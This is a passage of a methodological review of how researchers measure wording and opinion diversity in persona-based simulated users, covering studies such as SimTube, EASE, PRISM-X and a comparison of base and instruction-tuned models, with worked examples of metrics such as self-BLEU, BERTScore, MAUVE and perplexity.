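The study also compared prompts that models wrote from personas with prompts written by people. The two persona-based collections had compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47 for the human-written ones, and they scored worse on the other four measures too. The results table doesn't include prompt lengths or collection sizes, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if these were matched.

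Detail in a persona can still change the content of an answer. One prompt was about what the writer would do after aliens gave them the power to solve any problem on Earth. With the persona "an academic", DeepSeek's answer was to document the knowledge and submit it to peer review. With the persona of an academic who specialises in historical clothing, its answer was to replace fast fashion with sustainable textiles. In other cases the persona changed only the framing. When the prompt was for day trips near San Francisco, Llama 70B's answers included Palm Springs, in southern California, whether it had no persona, a short one or a detailed one.

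To compare content, Kambhatla and colleagues measured the similarity between embeddings of DeepSeek's answers with short and detailed personas. The average was 0.79, which they interpret as high overlap. But answers to the same prompt share a subject, so a fairer baseline would be the similarity between two unrelated personas' answers to that prompt. Similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts (a rank correlation of 0.36), perhaps because the persona has less influence on the answer when the instructions are detailed.

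### Simulated comments on videos

*SimTube* (Hung, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that gives video makers simulated audience comments before they publish. Models transcribe the video's speech, describe its images and write a summary with keywords. The tool uses embeddings to compare the keywords with more than 8,000 personas and selects the 30 closest. A language model then writes comments as those personas. Hung and colleagues added the personas because comments based on the summary alone lacked variety of opinion.

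The paper compares the full system with a version that had no personas and with real YouTube comments. The persona comments were the most varied in wording, as measured by self-BLEU and the number of distinct n-grams, and the real comments were the most varied in meaning, as measured by BERTScore. The paper shows the self-BLEU and BERTScore results in a chart, but its text gives only their direction, not exact values.

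BERTScore compares two texts by the embeddings of their tokens. These embeddings depend on the surrounding words, so "film" and "video" can be close when people use them in the same sense. BERTScore matches each token in the first text to the most similar token in the second and averages the similarities. It then repeats this in the other direction and combines the two averages. A lower average BERTScore between pairs of comments in a set means more variety in meaning.

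| | With personas | Without personas | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments scored by program | 671 | 1,141 | 18,338 |
| Their average length in characters | 286 | 100 | 86 |
| Average length in the sample rated by people | 233 | 98 | 108 |
| Relevance (out of 7) | 5.25 | 5.31 | 4.30 |
| Believability (out of 7) | 5.29 | 5.18 | 4.40 |
| Helpfulness (out of 7) | 5.21 | 4.72 | 4.19 |

In the sample that people rated, the persona comments were more than twice as long as the real ones. The paper gives no unit for these lengths, but the printed comments show that they are in characters.

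The 25 raters judged relevance, believability and helpfulness but not variety, so their ratings can't confirm either finding about variety. They rated the longest comments most helpful, which is unsurprising because a longer comment has more room for advice. But length doesn't explain why they found the generated comments more relevant and believable, because the comments without personas were slightly shorter than the real ones and still scored about a point higher on relevance.

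### How far length could explain the wording result

The count of distinct n-grams per comment depends on length. At about six characters per word, including the space, a persona comment has roughly 48 words and a real one 14. A comment can't contain more distinct words than it has words, so the persona comments would almost certainly score higher even if they were quite repetitive. The chart also includes a version corrected for length, but the text doesn't indicate which comments score higher on it. That correction puts long comments at a disadvantage, because the share of distinct words tends to fall with length. If the persona comments still had the highest share, this would be good evidence that their vocabulary is more varied.

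Length affects self-BLEU in two opposite ways. Longer comments contain more n-grams, so they have more chances to match each other by coincidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 random ten-word sentences, each sentence was compared with 999 others, which contained about 9,000 word pairs. With thirty-word sentences, they would contain about 29,000, and each pair would be about three times as likely to have a match. If this were the only effect, the persona comments' greater length would raise their self-BLEU, and their low score would be stronger evidence of diversity.

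But extra length also makes stock phrases a smaller share of each comment. Suppose every comment begins with the same five words and continues with words that nobody else uses. If the comments are ten words long, the precisions are 5/10, 4/9, 3/8 and 2/7, so self-BLEU-4 is 0.39. If they are thirty words long, the precisions are 5/30, 4/29, 3/28 and 2/27, and the score is 0.12. The comments share the same opening in both cases, but the longer ones seem much more varied. This could explain at least part of the persona comments' advantage, since they are nearly three times as long as those without personas.

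A comment with fewer than four words contains no 4-grams, so many programs give it a self-BLEU-4 of 0 even if another viewer wrote exactly the same comment.

Hung and colleagues also found that the real comments' self-BLEU rose in the full set of 18,338, and suggest that some of those comments are duplicates. That may be true, but self-BLEU usually rises with set size even without duplicates, and the set of real comments was 27 times as large as the set of persona comments. The researchers also compared equal numbers of real and persona comments, which removes the effect of set size but not the difference in length.

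The comments without personas also had more distinct n-grams per comment than the real ones, though they were only 17% longer. Length is less likely to explain this result than to explain the persona comments' lead over both groups, although counting per comment still favors longer comments somewhat. It is still unclear whether personas make the wording more varied or only make the model write more.

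Persona details are one source of new words. One persona lives in Nashville, works at a university and cares about the environment. Commenting on a video about visiting graduate schools and bars in New York, this agent mentioned sustainable travel and sent greetings from Nashville. Such details lower the overlap with other comments whether or not they are useful to the video maker. Of the eight video makers who tried the tool, some found the persona comments engaging, but one said, "Their replies don't bring new ideas." The next section describes the reverse case, in which personas change simulated social media users' opinions but not their wording.

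The finding that real comments vary more in meaning is also uncertain. BERTScore takes the best match for each token, and a longer text offers more tokens to match, so long comments could look more alike. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, almost all the differences between sources disappeared after the texts were cut, leaving scores between 0.659 and 0.667 on one news collection. However, the real YouTube comments also varied more in meaning than the comments generated without personas, which were nearly as short. A real difference is plausible because all the generated comments for a video were based on one summary, and the tool chose personas close to the video's topic. Hung and colleagues add that some real comments were off-topic, which raises their variety in meaning without giving the video maker useful feedback.

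### Matching length before comparing

The simplest correction is to draw the same number of texts from each population, cut them to the same number of words and recalculate the scores. Repeating this with several random draws shows how much the result depends on which texts were drawn. Smaller samples also make self-BLEU practical on large collections. For about 50,000 instructions, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimated that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours.

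Cutting has its own bias because it keeps only the beginning of each text. In the example with the shared five-word opening, cutting the thirty-word comments to their first ten words would raise self-BLEU from 0.12 to 0.39, while keeping their last ten words would lower it to 0. Researchers should therefore score both the openings and later passages. If the two scores differ, the population probably has a stock way of starting or finishing.

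Cutting every answer to the length of the shortest is also impractical when somebody has written only "no". One alternative is to compare answers of similar length, such as agents' answers of 10 to 20 words with residents' answers in the same range. This leaves the answers intact, but it can exclude people whose opinions take longer to explain. Reporting the number of answers in each range beside the scores shows readers how much of each population the comparison covers.

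Sometimes the texts being compared are already about the same length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reanalysed essays that people had written alone or with the help of one of two language models. The essays averaged 375, 372 and 370 words, with compression ratios of 2.90, 2.94 and 3.06. The essays with higher ratios, which are less varied, were slightly shorter, so length can't explain the loss of variety.

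The average length of the answers and its spread should appear beside every score, because people also differ in how much they write. Kambhatla and colleagues found that DeepSeek's answers varied less in length with personas than without them, and least with detailed personas. Cutting all the answers to the same number of words would hide this loss of variation.

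## Simulated social media users: variety within each agent and between agents

A survey respondent usually gives one answer to a question, but a social media user posts repeatedly. If a researcher scores all the posts as one pool, the result may mix repetition within each agent's posts with similarity between agents.

Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, each write two posts about the new road, using only the sentences "please build the road" and "save our old trees", which share no words.

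| | Ana's posts | Ben's posts | Distance, all posts pooled | Distance within agents | Distance between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slogan each | Road, road | Trees, trees | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Both slogans each | Road, trees | Road, trees | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

These are cosine distances between word counts, and the last column compares all of Ana's words with all of Ben's. When each agent has one slogan, both repeat themselves but have nothing in common with each other. When each has both slogans, Ana and Ben post the same two slogans, and neither repeats a post. The four posts are the same in both rows, so any score calculated without using authorship is the same too. Pooled self-BLEU-4, for example, is 1 in both cases. Calculated separately for each agent, it is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

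In a large population, the pooled average distance barely reflects how much each agent repeats itself. If 500 agents write ten posts each, only nine of the 4,999 other posts compared with any given post are by the same agent. Even if every agent posted a single sentence ten times, the average would hardly fall as long as the agents' sentences differed. Pooled self-BLEU would rise to 1, but it would also be 1 if every copy came from a different agent.

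*MiroBench*, a benchmark of simulated Reddit discussions, calculates self-BLEU-4 over a whole thread. That is reasonable if most people comment once. In a thread where two people argue at length, a high score might only mean that each person repeats their own phrases.

### How EASE measures variety in posts

Sarangi and colleagues designed EASE to divide a social simulation into its environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation, so that researchers can change one part and keep the rest fixed. In one case study, they used it to find out what makes agents' posts more varied. They ran two scenarios for ten steps each. In the first, three protesters, two journalists and four attendees post about an AI industry conference. In the second, a community of six users encounters a false claim that a common household item causes serious health problems.

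Two of the measures describe each agent separately, and the researchers average them over the agents:

- The type-token ratio is the share of an agent's words that are distinct.
- Opener variety is the share of an agent's posts that begin with a distinct run of five words. It is meant to detect stock openings, but it is strict: "What a great point, Sam" and "What a great point, Lee" count as different.

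The paper's hypothesis also mentions self-BLEU, but the paper doesn't define it. The sample output in *study schema*, part of the software's documentation, lists a self-BLEU score for each agent and an average, which suggests that the program compares an agent's posts only with that agent's other posts.

Inter-agent distinctiveness measures variety between agents. It is the average cosine distance between agents' total word counts, over all pairs of agents with at least two posts. In the example above, it would be 1 if each agent posted a different slogan and 0 if each posted both.

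Without idf weights, common words have a large effect on the distance between agents. Suppose two agents both write "the" ten times, "to" eight times and "and" six times. One also writes "jobs" five times, and the other writes "privacy" five times. Their distance is only 0.11, although they raise different concerns. Plain idf, calculated from the two agents, would raise it to 1. An advantage of raw counts is that they don't depend on the size of the population.

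But they are sensitive to how much each agent writes. Suppose two agents pick words independently from exactly the same distribution, and s is the probability that two randomly picked words are identical. After n words each, their expected distance is approximately

(1 − s)/(1 − s + ns)

If s is 0.01, the distance is about 0.50 after 100 words and 0.09 after 1,000. The agents have identical habits in both cases, but short samples differ more by chance. The type-token ratio has a similar bias. A change that makes agents post less can therefore seem to make them more varied, both individually and as a group.

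### Four changes to the simulation

| What Sarangi and colleagues changed | Wording within agents | Wording between agents | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o | More varied | More varied | – |
| Temperature | Little change | Little change | – |
| Personas, from thin to rich | Little change | Little change | More varied |
| Goal stated in the action prompt | Little change | Large change | – |

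The larger model's posts were clearly more varied. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that such a trend would make repetition less of a problem as models improve, but two models from 2024 are too few to establish a trend, and the study file lists only one run per model and scenario. The researchers present the case studies as demonstrations of their method, not as definitive findings.

The temperature result is surprising because raising the temperature clearly made the wording more varied in Tevet and Berant's tests. The simulation paper doesn't state which temperatures it compared, so the range may have been too narrow. The agents' instructions and the posts they had already read may also have limited the effect.

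Richer personas barely changed the wording scores of GPT-4o-mini's posts. To find out whether the added detail had any effect at all, the researchers asked the agents probe questions at each step, including how optimistic they were about AI's impact on society, from 1 to 10, and whether they believed the false health claim. They averaged each agent's answers and calculated the standard deviation of those averages across agents. The agents with rich personas differed more from each other. This is the reverse of SimTube, where the persona comments were the most varied in wording but not in meaning.

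The standard deviation of the agents' averages measures only variety between agents. An agent that alternates between 2 and 8 has the same average as one that always answers 5, so the score doesn't measure how much each agent's answers vary.

The second method scored the opinions in the posts. Sarangi and colleagues used a small natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. They compared every conference post with the claim "AI is beneficial and society should embrace it." Each post's score is the estimated probability that it supports the claim minus the estimated probability that it contradicts it, so scores run from −1 to 1. Scores were more spread out with rich personas.

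The paper reports no comparison with human judgements of the same posts, so the accuracy of these scores is unknown. A journalist who quotes a protester, for example, might get the protester's score. The scores also depend on how clearly a post states its position. A vague post in favour of AI might score 0.3 and an enthusiastic one 0.9, which would widen the spread even though both writers agree. If rich personas make agents write more bluntly, the spread could grow without any new disagreement. The paper also doesn't explain whether the spread is between agents' average scores or between individual posts, so part of the spread could come from agents whose own posts are inconsistent.

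The probe answers don't depend on the inference model, and they changed in the same direction, so it is fairly likely that personas really affect opinions, at least in these two scenarios. Rich personas may not always have this effect, though. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that adding attributes such as education and decision style can bring personas closer together in a model's embeddings and make agents' behaviour less varied.

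A wider spread of opinions can also be an error. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) based agents on respondents to a 2020 US election survey and had them repost and follow each other on an imitation of Twitter. With full personas, the network split almost completely by party. When the researchers removed whom each agent loved or hated, its party and its voting history, but kept its ideology and the issues it considered important, ties between the parties rose to nearly the level found in studies of real Twitter users. Both versions used the same respondents, so the extra division came from turning their answers into instructions. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records positions even on questions the respondent hardly cares about, and that the model acts on all of them. Adding non-political interests to the personas did not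 reduce the division.

### How the stated goal changed the distance between agents

For the last comparison, Sarangi and colleagues kept the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, and gave the agents one of three instructions for choosing an action. The instructions encouraged agents to reason carefully in line with their persona, to react impulsively, or to reach as large an audience as possible. Variety within agents hardly changed, but the average distance between agents varied more across the three instructions than between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

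A researcher who compares two models with one prompt might therefore find a difference smaller than the one a change of prompt would make. Sarangi and colleagues conclude that prompting can make up for a weaker model. This is true of the distance score, but they had no human posts from the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether the most distinctive agents were also the most realistic.

The amount of text is another possible explanation, because an impulsive agent may write shorter posts. In the paper's case study on engagement, prompts greatly changed activity. A small Qwen model took about 16 actions per active agent in each episode, and 28% of them were posts. When the researchers told it to act realistically and reason first, it took about two actions, and 3% were posts. Each active agent therefore went from more than four posts per episode to fewer than one in every ten episodes. If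 the prompts in the style study had changed the amount of text by nearly as much, the type-token ratio should have changed too. It hardly did, so length probably doesn't account for the whole difference between the three instructions.

### Human and simulated users of the same chatbots

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with humans that the EASE study lacked. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had described themselves and rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots in each of four settings: any topic they liked, something related to their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and stated preferences, and held conversations of the same length with the same chatbots. This produced about 8,500 conversations with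 real users and as many with simulated ones.

Kirk and colleagues joined all of a user's messages in each conversation, calculated an embedding of the combined text and measured cosine distances between embeddings. They measured variety within users by comparing each user's conversations across the four settings, and variety between users by comparing every pair of users within one setting. The simulated users changed less from one setting to another than humans did, and resembled each other more.

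The difference between simulated and human populations was especially clear in how much users varied from one another. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of distances, was above 0.90 in every setting, so there is a distance that more than 90% of the simulated pairs fall below and more than 90% of the human pairs exceed. The contrast was strongest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where the human conversations were the most varied of any setting and the simulated ones were still tightly clustered.

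D measures how completely two distributions separate, not how far apart they are. If every human pair had a distance of 0.52 and every simulated pair 0.50, D would be 1. The p-values add little because each person belongs to hundreds of pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Still, the difference is unlikely to be trivial, because the study also found that the two groups talked about different things. Simulated users favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Some clusters of conversations came only from humans, including those about abortion, Israel and Palestine, and events after GPT-4o's training.

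The embedding distances combine these differences in topic with differences in style. A model rated the users' messages from 1 to 10 for several traits. Humans averaged 7.28 for naturalness and simulated users 2.27, because the simulated messages were consistently polished and wordy. Simulated users also repeated details from their profiles more often (3.62 against 1.36). They were still much more similar to each other than the humans were, even though repeating details from different profiles should have made them less alike.

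All the simulated users ran at a temperature of 0.1, which may have reduced their variety. Kirk and colleagues also describe their method as widely used but relatively simple, so a newer model or one trained to imitate users might do better.

Despite their lack of variety, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the humans did overall. But they matched the favourite of the person they were playing in only 32% of cases, when guessing would give 25%. A developer could therefore have used them to learn which chatbot people prefer on average, but would have learned very little about what a particular user prefers.

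### When personas have opposite effects

Changing agents' personas can make them differ more from each other while making each one more repetitive. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) ran chatroom conversations with eight models and measured the embedding similarity of consecutive messages by different agents and of successive messages by the same agent. Both similarities were higher than in human conversations.

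Personas written by people made different agents' messages less similar than social roles written by a model did, which is closer to human conversation. But they usually made each agent's own messages more similar, which is less like human conversation. In debates, the difference within agents was not significant. A pooled average could have hidden both changes.

Bian and colleagues suggest that fixed personas lead agents to return to the same themes and phrases. Some of this repetition is desirable, because a real person is also recognisable from one message to the next. Their between-agent measure compares messages that answer each other, so it partly reflects whether the agents stay on topic as well as how similar their styles are.

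For numerical scores, a researcher can separate the two kinds of variation by splitting the variance. When all agents have the same number of scores, the total variance is the variance of the agents' averages plus the average variance within each agent. *Stable Personas* (2026) used a related statistical model for repeated conversations with the same personas. Differences between personas accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the agents' self-ratings, and fluctuations between conversations for 6.8%. The personas were deliberately different in intensity, so these shares don't describe simulated populations in general. Splitting the variance of EASE's stance scores in this way would have shown how much of the wider spread came from disagreement between agents.

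### A simulated concert audience

In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) created ten agents that post live-chat messages while a person watches a recorded performance by the group LOONA. Each agent had a persona with its own way of chatting, and most had a favourite member of the group. One usually stays silent until her favourite appears, and another writes mainly in emojis. Eleven K-pop fans watched the four-minute video once with these agents and once with ten without personas.

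Self-BLEU-2 and the share of exact repeats were both lower with personas, with paired effect sizes of −3.48 and −1.41. Each effect size is the average difference between a participant's two sessions divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so a large value can reflect a very consistent difference rather than a large one. Without personas, the agents often copied examples from their prompt. In one session, all ten agents wrote "orbits assemble" at the same time.

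Kim and colleagues pooled each session's messages for self-BLEU, so the score doesn't show which agents were repeating what. It also favours the agents with personas because they wrote fewer messages, and a larger set offers more possible matches. The average message counts add up to about 243 per session with personas and 318 without. The temperature settings, however, favour the agents without personas. The researchers used 0.7 with personas and 1.2 without, because otherwise the output without personas collapsed even further. At equal temperatures, the gap in wording would probably have been wider.

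They also measured "profile spread", the difference between the highest and lowest agent on habits such as message length, emoji use and number of messages. The median gap in number of messages was one without personas, when all ten agents posted at almost every opportunity, and 23 with them. With personas, the quietest agent averaged 9 messages and the most active almost 32. This measure depends on only two agents, so a single quiet one could produce a large spread even if the other nine were identical. The averages for all ten show that the other nine also differed here, although five agents averaged between 28 and 32.

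The participants noticed little of this. They rated the audience with personas as more natural (5.45 against 4.00 out of 7), but their ratings of engagement, emotion and connection with the audience hardly differed. Even the naturalness result is uncertain, because its p-value was 0.045 and it was one of ten scores from eleven people. Eight of the eleven could not clearly make out individual personalities.

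Lower self-BLEU may not be the right goal for a concert chat. Several participants associated realism with repeated comments and synchronised reactions, and Kim and colleagues had seen fans chant their favourites' names in a real live chat. They used that chat to design the agents but did not calculate its self-BLEU, so it is unclear which of the two simulated audiences was closer to real fans.

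## Base and instruction-tuned models as simulated users

Most simulated users run on instruction-tuned models, including those in the PRISM-X study and the main EASE comparisons. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues argue that using instruction-tuned models causes much of the sameness that researchers blame on language models in general. They compared six base models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, to their instruction-tuned versions. Each model had to write what a real person said next in a conversation.

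The conversations came from Reddit threads, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat (two collections of people's chats with language models), MultiWOZ (people booking restaurants and hotels) and DialOp (pairs of people planning a trip). Each collection provided 306 to 1,024 contexts, and every model wrote eight continuations of each context. The base models received only the transcript, ending with the name of the next speaker, while the instruction-tuned models were also told to continue as the user. No model received a written persona, though MultiWOZ and DialOp supplied the speaker's goals.

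### A base model as a mixture of speakers

A base model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, and the text rarely describes them. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the model as a mixture over speakers. To continue a conversation, it in effect guesses what kind of person is talking and writes what such a person might say:

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(u | c, z), summed over z

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next utterance, and z is everything about the speaker that the text leaves out, such as personality, beliefs and mood.

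Suppose 60% of a town's residents support the new road. When someone asks whether the town needs it, supporters answer yes 90% of the time and opponents 10%. For an unknown resident, the probability of a yes is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. Now suppose the resident has already written "save our old trees", which 2% of supporters and 20% of opponents would write. The probability that this person is a supporter falls to 0.012/(0.012 + 0.08), or 0.13, and the probability of a yes falls to 0.20. A few words of real dialogue can therefore provide some of the information that a persona would.

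In this account, instruction tuning replaces the mixture with a single assistant's voice that depends much less on who is speaking. The theory is an idealisation, because a base model would match real speakers only if its training text were representative and its training had fully converged. Kang's (2026) dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*, which includes an earlier version of the study, adds that a model only has to behave as if it kept track of speakers, without representing them explicitly.

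The mixture also affects how to interpret variety. If the context contains little information about the speaker, eight continuations may sound like eight different people. Kang and colleagues don't count contradictions between such runs as errors, since a short description fits many people. A researcher who wants eight consistent answers from one agent has to add each new trait to the context or begin with a long life story.

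### Perplexity on human text and on the model's own

A model's perplexity on its own samples and its perplexity on human text each say little about a simulated population, but the two are more informative as a pair. If the model wrote exactly as people do, both kinds of text would come from the same distribution, and on average it would find them equally predictable. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, express this condition as

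H(model) = L(human text, model)

where H is the model's average surprise per token at its own text and L is its average surprise per token at human text. The two perplexities are exp(H) and exp(L). On Reddit they were:

| Model | Base, human text | Base, own text | Instruction-tuned, human text | Instruction-tuned, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
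| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 17.9 | 36.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 23.3 | 129.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B has a perplexity of about 3 on its own text, equivalent to choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step, and 86 on real Reddit comments. Across the five collections, instruction tuning raised perplexity on human text in all 30 comparisons between base and tuned models, and lowered perplexity on the model's own text in 29.

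In 26 of the 30 cases, the base model's own text was less predictable to it than the human text, by a factor of up to 2.5 on WildChat. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity, but the description in Kang's dissertation, "near-parity or reversed asymmetry", fits these results better. The instruction-tuned pattern also has exceptions. The model's own text was still less predictable to it than people's for Mistral-24B on both chatbot collections and for Llama on WildChat.

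Cao and colleagues suggest that the base models' excess comes from errors that build up during generation. A base model occasionally picks a rare token, which becomes part of the text it has to continue, and the unfamiliar context makes it less certain about the next token. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already measured this rise in uncertainty in GPT-2. Cao and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that, on ordinary prose, uncertainty rose nearly as much in the larger models as in the smaller ones. Instruction tuning made a model's own text more predictable to it but human text less predictable, as Kang and colleagues also found.

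A model needs low perplexity on human text as well as parity between that figure and its perplexity on its own text. A program that picks every word at random from a vocabulary of 5,000 has a perplexity of 5,000 on both its own text and any human text that uses those words, but its output is gibberish. A researcher could also lower a base model's temperature until the two perplexities agreed, but Cao and colleagues found that this makes the model fit human text worse.

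Perplexity on human text depends on the set-up, so a claim that base models fit human text better holds only for a particular way of presenting the conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) also scored users' messages from WildChat, but the perplexity of Llama-3-8B fell from 98.3 as a base model to 26.2 after instruction tuning. Kang and colleagues measured 4.3 for the base version of the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B and 5.3 for the instruction-tuned version. Naous and colleagues included opening messages, which are hard to predict with no conversation before them, while Kang and colleagues scored only later turns. The format of the prompt may also have put the base model at a disadvantage.

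The pair also can't show whether the model distinguishes between speakers. Suppose half the residents always answer yes and half always answer no. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5, whoever is speaking, has a perplexity of 2 on both its own answers and the residents'. A model that gives each resident's actual answer a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1 on both. Each model's two perplexities are equal, but only the second model would produce agents who stick to their opinions.

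Small groups barely affect overall perplexity. If 99% of the human tokens had a perplexity of 10 and the remaining 1%, all from one minority group, had a perplexity of 1,000, the overall perplexity would be only 10.5.

### Variety among eight continuations

Kang and colleagues measured the diversity of the eight continuations of each context with self-BLEU, self-BERTScore (the average BERTScore between the continuations) and the Vendi score. The Vendi score is the effective number of different texts, so here it can't exceed 8. The table gives the Reddit results before and after instruction tuning.

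| Model | Self-BLEU | Self-BERTScore | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 6.4 → 4.8 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 6.2 → 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.17 | 0.48 → 0.61 | 6.5 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.01 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.63 | 6.4 → 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.64 | 6.5 → 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.01 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.65 | 6.3 → 3.3 |

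Instruction tuning reduced variety by both embedding measures in all 30 comparisons, and by self-BLEU in 29. The exception was Mistral-24B on WildChat, where self-BLEU improved from 0.090 to 0.060 but the Vendi score fell from 6.0 to 5.5. The instruction-tuned version's continuations shared fewer phrases but were closer in meaning, so a researcher relying on self-BLEU alone would have chosen it as the more varied model.

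A separate test also found less variety after instruction tuning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports ten answers from each version of Qwen3-14B to each of 200 factual questions, grouped by shared word pairs. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups on average and the instruction-tuned model's formed 3.58. Because the groups depend on wording, some of the base model's groups may differ only in phrasing. Variety is also less desirable when a question has one correct answer.

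Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates within each context before scoring, which probably made the gap between base and instruction-tuned models look smaller than it is. If all eight continuations are identical, only one remains, so self-BLEU is undefined and the average leaves out that context, even though it is among the worst cases of collapse. The Vendi score still reflects such collapse, because it can't exceed the number of distinct texts that remain. Instruction-tuned models are more likely to repeat themselves word for word, so the conclusion that they vary less still holds.

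It is also unclear which version of self-BLEU the study used. The appendix describes scoring each continuation with all the others as references, but a figure caption describes scoring every pair. The two versions gave 1 and 0.143 for the copied group A, so the published values can rank the models within this study but shouldn't be compared with self-BLEU values from other studies.

A more serious limitation is that there is no human diversity score for comparison. Each context has only one real continuation, so nobody knows how much eight people's replies would have differed, and a Vendi score of 6.4 could be too high. Some of the base models' variety comes from errors. In one WildChat conversation, a person who had asked whether the chatbot was ChatGPT-4 next wrote "What version are you". In place of that message, the base Mistral-24B wrote "How can we make you the me?" and the instruction-tuned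 version wrote "What can you do?"

These scores, like a model's perplexity on its own samples, measure how much the replies to one conversation vary, not how much the agents in a population differ from each other. A model could write eight very different replies to every conversation and still give all its agents the same range of replies.

### MAUVE, step by step

For a comparison across conversations, Kang and colleagues used MAUVE, which takes its name from the paper that introduced it, *MAUVE* (2021). The calculation has five steps:

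1. Take the human continuation of every context and one randomly chosen model continuation of the same context.
2. Calculate an embedding of each continuation, without the conversation before it.
3. Sort all the embeddings into clusters, about one for every ten contexts, and record the share of human texts (P) and of model texts (Q) in each cluster.
4. Mix the two sets of shares, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculate how far each is from the mixture by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P ln(P/R), and likewise for Q.
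5. Convert the two divergences to exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c × KL(P‖R)), where c is a fixed constant, and plot them against each other for all values of λ between 0 and 1. The score is the area under that curve.

The score is 1 if the shares are identical. It falls if the model misses things that people write or writes things that they don't. Suppose there are only two clusters, support for the road and opposition to it. If the residents are evenly divided and every agent supports the road, the score is 0.89 when c is 1 and 0.28 when c is 5, so MAUVE scores are comparable only if they use the same constant c. These two scores would be the same if all the residents supported the road and the agents were evenly divided.

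| Range of MAUVE over six models | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

Kang and colleagues emphasise the MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97 that the larger base models reached on Reddit and the two chatbot collections. No base model came close on the two task-based collections, and on MultiWOZ both Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher after instruction tuning. The task-based collections are smaller, which may partly explain the lower scores. The study doesn't report a MAUVE score between two samples of human replies, which would show how high a model could be expected to score.

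MAUVE can also miss a loss of diversity within each context, because it uses only one continuation per context. On both chatbot collections, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B repeated itself more than any other model, with Vendi scores of 3.3 and 3.2, yet it had the highest MAUVE of the instruction-tuned models. Its replies as a set resembled human replies, but its alternative replies to any one conversation varied little.

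Because the embeddings don't include the conversation, MAUVE would hardly change if someone shuffled the model's replies so that each one answered the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about population-level measures in general, which can look right even when individual simulated users pursue the wrong goal.

### What speakers do with their turns

Two simulated users can word their messages differently and still do the same things in the same order. To compare what speakers do, Kang and colleagues used a classifier that labels each turn in MultiWOZ with its dialogue acts, such as giving information, making a request or saying thanks. They counted sequences of one, two and three turns and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the human and simulated frequencies, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical.

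| Distance from human dialogue acts | One turn | Three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, base | 0.181 | 0.330 |
| Mistral-24B, instruction-tuned | 0.195 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.119 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.180 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.184 | 0.389 |

The study acknowledges one exception, Qwen2.5, whose instruction-tuned version was clearly closer to people on single turns and about level with the base model on longer sequences. The instruction-tuned version of the smaller Qwen2.5 was also closer to people at both lengths, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B was closer on single turns. Most of the differences are small, and the classifier's labels exactly matched the human annotations for only 88.6% of the real turns. The evidence that base models behave more like people in task conversations is therefore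 weaker than the evidence that they vary more.

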